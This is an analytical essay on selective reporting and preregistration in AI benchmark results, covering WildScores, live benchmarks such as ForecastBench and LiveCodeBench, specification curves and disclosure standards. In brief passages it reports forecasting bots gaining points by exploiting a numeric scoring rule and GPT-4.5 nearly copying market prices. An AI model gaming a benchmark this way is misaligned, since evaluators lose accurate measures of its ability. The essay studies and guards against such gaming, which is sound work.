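In the cases so far, the reader could see the full set of results, but developers choose which benchmarks to report when they announce a model. The WildScores collection in *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) holds 5,371 scores that developers published for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as a level of reasoning effort. The scores cover only 10.3% of the 52,392 possible pairs of configuration and benchmark, an average of about 15 benchmarks per configuration.

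The gaps remain large even between similar benchmarks. Lin and Lin paired each benchmark with the one whose description was most similar. Typically, about 36% of the configurations with a score on one of the two also had a score on the other.

Selective reporting would produce gaps like these. Suppose a developer ran 30 benchmarks and published only the 15 on which its model did best relative to rivals. If the model's lead varied between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points, its average lead on the published 15 would be nearly 4 points higher than on all 30. That excess would reflect both luck and real strength on the chosen tests.

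But a developer who ran only 15 benchmarks and published them all would leave the same gaps. Many benchmarks did not exist when the older models came out. Developers stop using a test once every leading model scores close to 100%, and they may skip one that is expensive or that needs abilities their model lacks, such as reading images. Lin and Lin also left out scores without a documented source or a usable scale, which explains some of the empty cells.

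Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests other companies' models, has a table of 605 configurations and 14 benchmarks that is 64.2% full. This is much fuller than WildScores, but more than a third of the table is empty even though the firm has no model of its own to promote. The difference between the two tables can't be attributed to selective reporting, because 14 benchmarks chosen by one firm are far easier to cover than the 148 in WildScores, which were gathered from many developers.

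Lin and Lin acknowledge that the missing scores may differ systematically from the published ones, and that they don't know how developers choose which scores to report. To test what effect selective reporting would have, they used BIG-bench, an older set of tasks for which almost every score is known. They hid some scores at random and others according to how high or low they were. Their overall ranking was less useful when the hiding depended on the scores. Selective reporting is therefore a reason for concern, but the experiment doesn't measure how often developers do it.

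Running the models on the benchmarks their developers left out would give better evidence. If a model consistently scored lower on them than its published scores predicted, after allowing for each benchmark's difficulty, selection would be more likely but not certain, because a developer also has little reason to test a skill it never trained the model for.

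## Fixing the window and the analysis in advance

A preregistration is a public, dated record of the evaluation and analysis plan, which the evaluator files before anyone knows the results. Clinical trials have long required registration, and psychologists and economists took it up after many published findings failed to hold up. Applied to a live benchmark, the argument for it has three steps:

1. A test keeps its stated error rate only if the choice of test does not depend on the results.
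2. A dated public plan lets outsiders check that the choice did not depend on them.
3. A significant result from a registered test therefore deserves more weight than the same result from an unregistered one.

The claim about error rates is slightly too strong, because an evaluator who corrects for a search also controls the error rate, though the test loses some power. The choice can also depend on old results. For example, an evaluator who picks hard problems because model A did well on them last year still has a valid test if this year's problems are new.

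Choosing a comparison in advance helps only if the choice is made before the data come in. In comparing ForecastBench entries with market prices, *The copier line* left two p-values uncorrected, for Cassi (0.004) and for the superforecasters (0.017), because other people had named both three weeks earlier. But the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, had singled out Cassi because it ranked so high on the same benchmark's market questions. Any luck in those forecasts both helped get Cassi named and lowered its p-value. The objection is weaker for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's human reference group since 2024.

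Readers also need to be able to find the plan. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, studied ways of choosing the best of five programs that a model had written for each LiveCodeBench problem. Hu lists five preregistered expectations and reports that one failed, because tests written by a model did not choose better than a model's own judgment. Reporting the failure is a sign of good faith, but the paper does not point to a dated copy of the plan, so a reader cannot confirm that it came before the analysis. In the published list, Hu also commits to using a common set of problems for all methods but does not say which problems to leave out, and the main comparison used 2,888 of 3,165 runs.

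How much more weight a registered result deserves depends on what the developer might otherwise have done. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that A is better than B and an 80% chance that they are equally good. After a significant win for A,

odds that A is better = earlier odds × P(win if A is better) / P(win if they are equal)

With one registered window and 80% power, a win for A is 0.80/0.025 = 32 times as likely if A is better than if the models are equal, and it raises the probability that A is better from 20% to 89%. If the developer reported the best of a year's 78 windows, equal models would produce a win for A at least 26% of the time. The ratio would then be at most 1/0.26 = 3.8, and the probability at most 49%. If the developer would have used the same window anyway, registration doesn't change the strength of the evidence, but it lets readers see that the window was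 fixed in advance. Registration doesn't correct for contaminated items, or for standard errors calculated as if related problems were independent.

### What the plan has to settle

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices that a researcher can adjust until the desired result appears. They concern behavioral experiments, in which researchers give language models economic games or moral dilemmas and study the responses. The choices fall into seven groups: the model, the tools and memory around it, the prompt, the design of the experiment, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting.

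Benchmark evaluators have many of these choices too. They can give a model more tokens to think with, retry failed answers, drop refusals or count them as wrong, and loosen the rule that extracts an answer from the text. The list does not include the date window, although one entry covers picking the items after seeing the results.

Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less exposed to this problem than experiments, because their test sets and metrics are fixed. A live benchmark is as easy to rerun as an ordinary one, but its test set is not fixed, so researchers have more choices.

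To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether models' numerical estimates drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, an effect called anchoring. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. On a scale where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ran from below zero to above 1. A researcher could therefore have reported strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Some of this spread probably reflects real differences between models and questions, so it doesn't give a false positive rate, and Vaccaro presents it only as an illustration.

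The table is a specimen plan for comparing two imaginary models on a live benchmark of programming contests.

| Field | Specimen entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Public registry, 20 December 2026 | Planning after the results |
| Data set and sources | First release that covers the whole window; all LeetCode and AtCoder problems | Switching version or platform |
| Window | 1 January 2027, 00:00:00 UTC, to 31 March 2027, 23:59:59 UTC | Moving either end |
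| Date that counts | Start of the contest that first used the problem | Using the date of the data release instead |
| Minimum size | 200 problems; if there are fewer, add whole months until 30 June, and give no verdict if there are still too few | Extending the window until A leads |
| Models | A, exact version, cutoff 31 August 2026; B, exact version, cutoff 30 June 2026 | Substituting a better variant or a weaker rival |
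| Settings | Prompt attached; 60,000 tokens per attempt; retries only after server errors; a refusal counts as wrong | Giving A more time or more chances |
| Metric and samples | Ten programs per problem; share that pass all hidden tests; equal weight for every problem | Switching to "at least one program passes" |
| Comparison | A minus B, paired, standard error clustered by contest | Reporting only a favorable subset |
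| Error level | 0.05, two-sided, for this comparison alone | Choosing a one-sided test afterwards |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, 14 days after the window closes; nobody calculates scores earlier | Stopping at a lucky moment |
| Withdrawn or late items | Remove a problem for both models if the contest withdraws it before the analysis; ignore problems added later | Removing only the problems that A failed |

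The minimum of 200 problems comes from a power calculation. LiveCodeBench added about 44 problems a month over two years, so three months would supply about 132. If the models disagree on a quarter of the problems, the power to detect a true 10-point gap is 63%. With 200 problems it is 81%, but collecting them would take five months.

The time zone can matter for items near the edge of the window. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) dates its ForecastBench submission 31 August, although the question set is dated 30 August. Time zones could explain the difference, because the 23:59:59 UTC deadline is the following morning in East Asia.

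The choice of which date to use matters more for forecasting questions. One ForecastBench question is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. A window based on publication dates would include it years before anyone could score it, while one based on resolution dates would mix forecasts made last week with ones made years earlier.

A plan can also be a file that software reads. *Energy-Arena* (2026), a live benchmark for energy forecasts, defines each contest in a configuration file that sets the quantity to forecast, the areas, the time zone, the deadlines, the metric and the method of averaging. The same file controls which submissions the system accepts and how it builds the leaderboard, so the published rules and the actual scoring are less likely to differ. If the operator publishes the file's history, readers can see every change.

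### Windows computed from a formula

Writing a new plan for every comparison is laborious. A rule-based window is one that a published formula computes from public dates, which leaves the reporter no choice. One such formula takes the latest three complete months after the newest training cutoff among the models compared. Number the months consecutively, and let C be the month of the newest cutoff and E the last complete month on the evaluation date. Then

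window = months E − 2 to E, if E − 2 is later than C

and otherwise the evaluator waits until month C + 3 is over.

Zhang and Stadie list the cutoffs of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as August and December 2025, so C is the later of the two, December 2025. On 10 July 2026 the last complete month is June, so the window runs from April to June. If a third model with a cutoff in May 2026 is added, its only clean complete month is June. The three models then have no common window until the end of August, when the window becomes June to August for all of them.

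The measured gap between the two older models will probably change even though the models haven't, because the new window shares only June with the old one. With 40 problems a month and the models disagreeing on a quarter of them, sampling noise alone gives the change in the gap a standard error of about 5 points. The operator should therefore keep the earlier comparison on record with its dates and publish the three-way comparison separately. A reporter free to quote whichever comparison looked better would again be choosing a window.

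Alternatively, each pair of models can have its own window, starting after the later of their two cutoffs. This uses more of the clean items, but the comparisons in the table then rest on different problems and may not give a consistent ranking. For example, A could beat B and B could beat C, while C beats A.

A formula removes the choice of window only if the reporter can't control its inputs. A developer who picks the rivals can move the window by including or leaving out a model with a late cutoff, and one who picks the evaluation date can wait for a better quarter. The rule should therefore specify when the evaluation takes place and which models enter, for example every model on the public leaderboard on the first day of the quarter. There should also be a record of when the formula was fixed, because someone who tries windows of three, four and six months before announcing a rule has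 still chosen the window after seeing the results.

If a developer has not published a training cutoff, the safest substitute is the model's release date, which LiveCodeBench uses. This may exclude several months of clean problems, but a model cannot have trained on material that appeared after its release unless the developer has updated it since. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the plan should give an exact version. If a developer states only the month of the cutoff, the evaluator should assume the last day of that month.

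Estimating a missing cutoff from the date at which the model's benchmark scores drop would make the window depend on the results, and a chance drop in one month could look like a cutoff. Asking the model about dated news events avoids this because those questions are separate from the benchmark. But a model may answer poorly on events from the last months of its training data, so the estimate could be too early.

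When a window holds too few problems, the evaluator should extend it forward, since extending it backward would bring in problems from before a cutoff. Waiting until the window has 200 problems does not raise the false positive rate, because the count does not depend on which model is ahead. If the evaluator cannot wait, they can report the score gap and its uncertainty interval without naming a winner.

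### Who sets the rules on real benchmarks

Live benchmarks differ in how much they leave to the person who reports a score.

*ForecastBench* (2024) describes an automated system that updates a bank of questions every night and samples from it every two weeks. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the system draws 500 questions ten days before forecasts are due. It publishes them at 00:00 UTC on the due date, and teams have until 23:59:59 UTC that day to answer. The operator publishes the forecasts a day later and ranks a new system after 50 days. A reliable estimate takes about that long, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

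FutureEval, the Metaculus series that compares bots with professional forecasters, relies more on staff, who write and curate the questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes.

| | ForecastBench | FutureEval bot tournament | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the questions | Software, from a question bank | Metaculus staff | Three contest websites |
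| When systems answer | Within a day of publication | Within 90 minutes of publication | Any time after the contest |
| Who sets the dates that count | The operator | The operator, by season | Whoever reports the score |
| Main choices left open | Systems to enter, leaderboard to cite, changes in scoring | Annulled questions, weights, changes to questions and bots | Dates, platforms, difficulty levels, metric |

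Metaculus made several decisions after questions had opened. It annulled 29 of the 227 spring questions that only bots answered, but only one of the 100 that the professionals also answered. If the annulment rate were the same for both groups, a split this lopsided would occur in about 2 of every 10,000 seasons, so the shared questions may have had more careful checks. Metaculus also changed how it scored some numeric questions, because certain bots were gaining points by giving no probability to fractions when the answer had to be a whole number. Both interventions are sensible, and a plan can allow for them by stating the conditions beforehand and, where possible, leaving the decision to someone who hasn't seen the scores.

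Some of these choices made little difference. Metaculus gives related questions less weight when it ranks the bots. Without the weights, the same ten bots would have qualified for the team that faced the professionals, but the eighth and tenth would have swapped places. Metaculus also varied the size of the team. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten all scored around −2. The team of four did best, so the official team size of ten was not the one most favorable to the bots.

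Developers may improve their bots during the four-month season, so a tournament result reflects both the original system and any changes its maintainer made.

FutureEval also has a leaderboard of plain models, which uses a rule-based window. Metaculus counts only the forecasts that a model makes within a year of its first one, because models tend to forecast worse as their training data ages. Each model therefore has its own window, and the scoring method compares models through the questions they share. The year starts at the first forecast rather than the training cutoff. If Metaculus first runs a model four months after its cutoff, it scores the model on months 4 to 16, but if it first runs the model after ten months, it scores months 10 to 22, when the model's knowledge is staler. Metaculus also has some choice over the questions, since it runs the models on "most" open questions rather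 than all of them.

The operator of an automated benchmark can still change the scoring. ForecastBench originally ranked systems by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Bastani and colleagues adjusted it for question difficulty, because systems that joined at different times had answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* then introduced the Brier Index, which rescales the score so that higher is better. The switch moved the projected date for AI to match superforecasters from March to May 2027, even though no new forecasts had been added. By July 2026 the institute thought that AI had probably matched them already.

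The index also drifts. *The copier line* found that the superforecasters' published market score fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they made all their forecasts in July 2024. The index depends on the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, and the newer ones were harder. A plan that names "the ForecastBench score" as its metric therefore needs to specify the version of the scoring code and the date of the reference values.

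### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Forecasting benchmarks have a protection that programming benchmarks lack, because developers must submit forecasts before the answers exist. No training data can contain the outcomes, and developers can't keep adjusting the prompt and rerunning the model until the score improves, as they can when a set of problems already has answers. But the evaluator may still be free to choose which forecasts to count and how.

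One of these choices is the horizon, the time between a forecast and the event. Some ForecastBench questions call for forecasts for up to eight dates, and the forecasts for the nearest dates resolve first. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* scored its systems on the 229 questions that had resolved by 16 September, 17 days after the question set's date. Its result therefore applies to short-range forecasts. Answers arrive day by day, so a reporter who hasn't fixed an analysis date can publish when the running score looks best.

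Leaderboards may also score questions before they resolve. ForecastBench explained in a presentation (2025) that it scored open market questions against the crowd's current forecast. A system that copied the crowd would have scored very well until the questions resolved. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 nearly did this on the leaderboard where models could see market prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly.

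Researchers can also leave open which subset of questions they will analyze. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* also used FutureX, a benchmark that publishes new questions weekly at four levels. It left levels 3 and 4 out of its main analysis because their questions are open-ended. The exclusion is reasonable, but readers cannot tell whether the researchers chose it before the scores arrived.

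An analyst who reuses old forecasting questions may also have to choose which round of each question to keep, because ForecastBench can ask the same question in several rounds and for several dates. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) kept one randomly chosen round for each question in its test set and published the seed, the number that lets others repeat the random draw. But an analyst could try many seeds before publishing one. The plan should therefore name the seed, or take it from a public number that doesn't exist yet, such as a future lottery result.

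Developers can also prepare for the types of question a benchmark asks. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that AI teams now know the format and data sources of ForecastBench's automatically generated questions, while both were new to the superforecasters in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this argument. Still, a system built around those data sources may do better on them than on unfamiliar questions.

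### Evidence from other fields

Registration is meant to solve a well-documented problem. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, describe a similar project in cancer biology that managed to repeat only 50 of 193 experiments and found effects that were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers. These projects do not show how much registration would have helped, because small samples and journals' preference for positive results also exaggerate published effects.

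The evidence that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results is mixed. Vaccaro cites three comparisons as early evidence, but one of them, by van den Akker and colleagues, matched registered psychology studies with similar unregistered ones and did not find smaller effects or fewer positive results. Another examined Registered Reports, which a journal accepts before the results exist. Early acceptance also removes the journal's preference for positive results, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of registering a plan.

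Even a clear drop in positive results would not prove that false positives had fallen. Researchers who register may test riskier ideas, and some of their null results may miss real effects. A better test would repeat registered and unregistered studies and compare how often each kind replicates. Live benchmarks would make this fairly easy, because an evaluator could take old claims of both kinds and rescore the same models on later items. The case for registering benchmark claims therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic of error rates, which is sound, and only weakly on registration's record in other fields.

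### Trial runs, short-lived models and surprises

The most serious objection is that a developer can run the evaluation privately, see that model A wins, and then register it. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their trial runs, including how many prompts and models they tried, and to confirm that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro accepts that researchers can still lie, but thinks a public record makes lying riskier.

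A live benchmark allows a stronger remedy, which is to register the window and analysis before the problems are published. A developer who registers in December for contest problems published from January can't learn the results from a trial run. Even if the developer first tries a hundred prompts on old problems, the registered test still has a 5% false positive rate. ForecastBench's one-day deadline works similarly, and it doesn't depend on the developer's honesty.

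Using new items does not stop a developer from registering many plans and publicizing only the successes. If A is no better than its rivals, ten independent registered tests have a 22% chance of producing at least one significant win for A. Registrations therefore have to be public from the start, under the developer's name. ForecastBench accepts at most three submissions from one email, according to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, but it runs a round every two weeks and allows anonymous entries. A team could enter dozens of systems a year and attach its name only to the best one.

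Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, draw the opposite conclusion from the low cost of AI experiments. They wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Their point has some force if anyone can rerun the experiment with different settings. But cheap reruns also make it easy to search for a good result, and published code reproduces only the version the researcher kept, without the discarded prompts.

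Collecting 200 new problems could take five months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. An evaluator could deal with this by registering a standing rule instead of a single comparison, such as testing each new flagship model against the current leader on the next 200 problems. Vaccaro's template also allows staged plans, in which evaluators set out in advance what they will do if circumstances change. For example, an evaluator could commit to using the complete months collected so far if a provider withdraws model B, and to giving no verdict if those months contain fewer than 200 problems.

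A developer who can't wait could publish a result on existing clean problems now, label it provisional, and register a test on new ones. The early figure is useful to customers who have to choose a model this month, but the developer may have seen the scores before settling the details of the analysis.

Registration takes time and work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers recommended it overall but said it could make projects longer and more stressful. They add that AI research venues do not require it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but these drew few submissions compared with the main conference.

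The plan can include several analyses if any single one seems arbitrary. An evaluator might register the latest three, six and twelve months and test the largest standardized lead among them. This protects against an unlucky choice of window and requires a much smaller correction than testing all 78 windows.

Although a strict plan might discourage researchers from looking for the unexpected, registration allows exploration as long as they separate planned tests from discoveries. An evaluator who notices in July that A does unusually well on graph problems can report this as exploratory and register a test on the graph problems that appear from August.

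Some unplanned findings are convincing even before that. When Hu's prediction about generated tests failed, the detailed results showed a difference that wasn't among the listed predictions. Using generated tests to choose a program replaced a correct first program with a wrong one in 2 of 2,089 cases, while relying on the model's judgment did so in 98. A difference that large would still be statistically significant after correcting for thousands of possible comparisons.

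## What a report of a live benchmark result should disclose

Preregistration protects the error rate of one analysis but doesn't show what other analyses would have found. Suppose a developer registers a test on problems from January to March and finds a 9-point lead. The result is valid for those months, but it doesn't show whether LeetCode problems alone, or problems from February to April, would have given the same answer. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes the choices as a decision tree and points out that a preregistered conclusion covers only a single leaf.

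Disclosure can help readers check a result even if the developer never planned the analysis. If the developer publishes both models' results on every problem, a reader can recalculate the difference in scores under other choices, such as a different date window, and measure how much the claim depends on the developer's choices.

### The minimum report

| Item | What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
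|---|---|---|
| Window | First and last date, time zone, and the reason for choosing them | Compare the dates with the training cutoffs |
| Data set | Release number, sources, and any problems removed | Rebuild the same set of problems |
| Size | Number of problems and of contests | Judge how noisy the scores are |
| Models | Exact versions, settings, training cutoffs and dates of the runs | Repeat the runs |
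| Search | Every model, variant, window, subset and metric examined, including discarded ones | Count the comparisons that could have become the claim |
| Gap | Paired difference, with a 95% interval that allows for related problems | See which true gaps are plausible |
| Correction | The method, and the family it covers | Apply a stricter or looser one |
| Plan | Any dated plan, and each departure from it with the reason | See which choices came after the scores |
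| Raw results | Each model's result on each dated problem | Recalculate everything above |

The most important thing to disclose is each model's result on each problem. Suppose model A solves 57.5% of the 120 problems from October to December 2026, and model B solves 47.5%. With only these averages, a reader must treat the scores as independent, which gives a 95% interval for the gap from −2.6 to 22.6 points. With the results for each problem, the reader can pair them. If A alone solved 21 problems and B alone solved 9, the interval narrows to between 1.2 and 18.8 points. The file needs only 240 pass-or-fail entries, and it can identify problems by number and date if the contest's license forbids copying the questions.

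The search is the one item that a reader can't fully check.

### The gap at every start date

A start-date plot shows how much a lead depends on where the window begins. An evaluator can draw one as follows:

1. Fix the end date at the newest problem that both models attempted.
2. For every possible start date, calculate A's score minus B's on the problems from that date to the end.
3. Plot the gap against the start date, with a paired 95% interval around it.
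4. Mark both models' training cutoffs and the start date that the developer used.

Suppose A's training cutoff was the end of March and B's was the end of June, so the clean window for both starts in July. There are 40 problems a month, and the models disagree on ten of them. The table gives the plotted values.

| Start of window | Problems | A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 40 | 5.0 points | −10.4 to 20.4 |
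| November | 80 | 10.0 points | −0.7 to 20.7 |
| October | 120 | 10.0 points | 1.2 to 18.8 |
| September | 160 | 7.5 points | −0.2 to 15.2 |
| August | 200 | 5.0 points | −1.9 to 11.9 |
| July | 240 | 4.2 points | −2.1 to 10.5 |

October, the start date the developer chose, is the only one with an interval that excludes zero. Readers can see this in the plot but not in the headline score.

Similar gaps at neighboring start dates don't confirm each other, because the windows share most of their problems. Each interval is also valid only for a start date chosen in advance. Pocock's method for repeated looks would cover all six start dates at once by extending each interval 2.45 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96. The October interval would then run from −1.0 to 21.0 points.

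Extending the line to start dates before July adds problems that B may have trained on. A sudden change there is a reason to suspect contamination, but a change in the mix of problems could look the same. The plot also keeps the end date fixed. If the developer might have chosen an earlier end date, the evaluator can use a triangular grid with one cell for each of the 21 windows of consecutive months in the six-month period.

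### The specification curve

Window, subset and metric can all vary at once. A specification is one complete combination of such choices, and a specification curve shows the result of every reasonable one. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, developed the method for social science. For a benchmark, it works as follows:

1. List the reasonable options for each choice, leaving out invalid and redundant ones.
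2. Calculate the gap between the models for every combination.
3. Plot the gaps from smallest to largest. Under each point, mark the window, subset and metric that produced it.
4. Test whether the results as a whole would be surprising if the models were equally good.

In the example, two windows, three sets of platforms and two ways of weighting the problems make 12 specifications. The table gives A's lead in each.

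| Window and platform | Every problem counts equally | Every difficulty level counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| October to December, both platforms | 10.0 points | 8.1 points |
| October to December, LeetCode | 15.0 points | 12.4 points |
| October to December, AtCoder | 5.0 points | 3.9 points |
| July to December, both platforms | 4.2 points | 2.6 points |
| July to December, LeetCode | 9.2 points | 7.0 points |
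| July to December, AtCoder | −0.8 points | −1.9 points |

The curve would rise from −1.9 to 15.0 points, with a median of 6.0. The marks underneath would show that the choice of platform matters most. A's lead is about 9 to 10 points larger on LeetCode than on AtCoder, and 5 to 6 points larger in the shorter window, while the weighting changes it by less than 3 points. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses this kind of display for ten research papers and marks the three choices that most often overturned each paper's result.

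A leads in 10 of the 12 specifications, but the specifications reuse the same problems, so this does not mean that A has a 10 in 12 chance of being better. For the joint test, the evaluator can reuse the score-swapping test for mined windows, but record the median of the 12 gaps after each round of swaps instead of the largest standardized gap. *Specification Curve Analysis*, a tutorial on the method, explains that the joint test doesn't require every specification to be significant. But the test doesn't establish the size of the gap in any one specification.

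The joint test is easy to leave out. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studied how the software around a language model affects its measured safety. Its main curve combines three choices of benchmarks, three of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers. These 18 specifications give 54 comparisons, and the paper reports how many are significant without correcting for their number. If none of the effects were real, about 2.7 of the 54 would still be significant at the 5% level on average.

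A developer who chooses which specifications go into the curve could raise its median by adding several near-copies of a favorable one. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) offers a framework for judging which analytic decisions belong in such an analysis. In the example, the two weightings are close to interchangeable, but LeetCode and AtCoder may test different skills. An evaluator should therefore draw a separate curve for each platform before treating their results as answers to the same question.

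Researchers also disagree about how to read these displays. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes focusing on the estimates, such as their smallest and largest values, from focusing on the specifications behind them. It cites an analysis with 3.6 billion specifications whose results suggested that political science research lacks robustness. According to the paper, most scholars prefer to focus on the specifications, but the usual graphs don't support that reading well. For a benchmark claim, I think the specifications matter more, because a reader who knows that A's lead comes mainly from LeetCode can decide whether LeetCode resembles their own work.

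### What existing standards require

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and introduces a public system that collects information about benchmarks and results. Its full checklist includes most of the minimum report. It covers how evaluators handled multiple comparisons, optional stopping and flexible analysis, and which hypotheses they specified beforehand. It also covers departures from the plan, with times and reasons, and any unreported runs on earlier model versions.

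The system itself covers only details that are likely to appear in published material, and leaves decisions made before or during a run to separate records such as preregistrations. Its results format has optional fields for the number of items, their identifiers and the uncertainty of a score, but no dedicated field for the first and last date of the items, which is the field most needed for a live benchmark.

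The measured compliance is poor:

- The median benchmark, out of 635, had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in.
- Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- None of the benchmarks had a link to a preregistration.

The preregistration link is the system's own field and may be empty because none of the imported sources supplies one, so the last figure does not show that nobody preregisters. The gaps in the settings are better evidence, because developers and outside evaluators had both reported results for 180 of the pairs. For those pairs, developers had filled in 0.0% of the basic settings and outside evaluators had filled in 16.6%.

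*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to what a live benchmark needs. It requires benchmark creators to disclose data sources and collection dates for each release. Researchers who use a model must report its exact version, its configuration and the date of the study. For comparisons between models, the guidelines recommend suitable significance tests and effect sizes instead of relying on averages.

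But these dates don't show which date window a score covers, so anyone who quotes a score has to state the window as well. Baltes and colleagues also cite a survey of 572 programming benchmarks, in which 82.5% did not address contamination and 64.0% reported a single pass without controlling for randomness.

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how to report the gap between two methods. It compares forecasting methods on 100 tasks and gives a 95% bootstrap interval, from 1,000 resamples of the tasks, for the difference between each pair of methods. It gives no intervals for single scores, because those would ignore the correlation between methods.

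The intervals support only part of the ranking. Chronos-2 was significantly ahead of the other models. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 came next, with average win rates of 83.3% and 79.6%, but Shchur and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner between them.

The intervals do not correct for multiple comparisons. Shchur and colleagues rejected a standard test that does, because it is often conservative and gives only a yes or no for each pair. Their full results cover 21 models, or 210 pairs. If all the models were equally good, about ten of the pairs' intervals would exclude zero on average. The claim that Chronos-2 is first needs no correction, because Chronos-2 has to beat every rival, but a reader who searches the table for any significant pair should apply one. Reporting corrected p-values beside the intervals would support both uses.

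### Wording that matches the evidence

Oh recommends replacing "state-of-the-art" with phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" when the lead is narrow or inconsistent. A claim from a live benchmark should also state the date window and the uncertainty. The table shows three invented claims rewritten this way.

| Claim | What the evaluator found | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "A is the best coding model." | A scored highest of 12 models, but a test for plausible winners kept three on the list. | "On 480 LeetCode and AtCoder problems from 2026, A scored highest, but the test could not rule out B or C as the best." |
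| "A has improved by 6 points." | The new version beat the old one by 6 points on the same 200 clean problems, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 12.9. | "The new version scored 6 points higher on the same problems, but the difference could be due to chance." |
| "B has overtaken A." | B trailed by 3 points on 120 problems in one quarter and led by 5 on 120 in the next. The interval for the change runs from −4.6 to 20.6 points. | "B scored higher than A this quarter, but the results do not show that their order has changed." |

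The longer versions are less exciting, and a developer who is the only one to adopt them may lose attention to rivals. Oh therefore wants conferences to check whether a paper's wording matches its evidence. The precedent is clinical medicine, where the CONSORT checklist requires researchers to disclose how they ran a trial, and the GRADE system rates the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation.

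### Auditing a claim

Suppose the developer in the earlier example announces that "A beats B by 10 points on the newest programming problems". A footnote gives the dates as October to December 2026, and a linked file contains both models' results since July.

A reader should check the dates first. The problems from October onwards are newer than both training cutoffs, but so are those from July to September, which the developer leaves out without giving a reason.

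The reader then recalculates the gap. A alone solved 21 problems and B alone solved 9, so A's lead is 12/120, or 10 points, as announced. An exact test on these 30 problems gives a p-value of 0.043. The developer's arithmetic is correct, and the result would be significant if the developer had fixed the window in advance.

On all 240 clean problems, A alone solved 35 and B alone solved 25. The lead falls to 4.2 points and the p-value rises to 0.25.

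The reader can account for the choice of window by applying the score-swapping test to all six possible start dates. If the models are equally good and disagree on ten problems a month, there is a 10.7% chance that at least one start date gives a standardized gap as large as October's, so the adjusted p-value is 0.11. If the developer would have announced a win over any of three rivals, a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to 0.32.

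Similarities among problems from the same contest could weaken the result further. If clustering by contest raised the standard error by 20%, the interval for October to December would run from −0.5 to 20.5 points, even without correction for the search.

The scores are weak evidence that A is better on recent problems, which the developer might argue in reply. A trailed by 1.7 points from July to September and led by 10 points afterward, a change of 11.7 points. The standard error of that change is 6.4 points, which gives a p-value of 0.07. The developer may also have chosen to split the data at October after seeing the scores, in which case this p-value is too low.

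A fair version of the announcement would read, "A scored 4.2 points higher than B on 240 problems from July to December 2026, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 10.5 points, so the test does not show which model is better." The audit doesn't show that the models are equal either, since the interval includes a 10-point lead for A.

### Trials that nobody reports

A developer who tried fifty prompts can report only one, and readers of the minimum report could not tell. Disclosure may therefore seem to burden only honest developers.

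Readers can use the raw results to check other windows and subsets, as in the audit, but the published file doesn't show private model variants, prompts or repeated runs. A signed statement that there were no others would help a little, because a leaked record could later prove it false.

A public log of submissions would provide part of the missing count. The benchmark's operator would record every submission when it arrives, including any the developer later withdraws. If the log showed nine variants, a reader could apply a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, to the announced win. The operator could publish the number of submissions immediately and withhold the scores until launch to protect unreleased products.

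The log covers only runs that go through the operator. If the problems and their hidden tests are public, a developer can score fifty variants on its own machines and submit only the best one. Keeping the tests secret would prevent this, but Shchur and colleagues point out that the operator then has to limit submissions and can't show researchers where their models fail. Baltes and colleagues add that a private benchmark requires trust in its creator and a way to run it without leaking the contents.

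The operator could instead run every model itself, with one published set of rules for dates, prompts and settings. This moves most of the developer's choices to the operator, who may also have an interest in the results. Some researchers worked on both *fev-bench* and Chronos-2, the model at the top of its table. This overlap is a reason for operators to publish raw results as well as their rules, though it is not evidence of bias.

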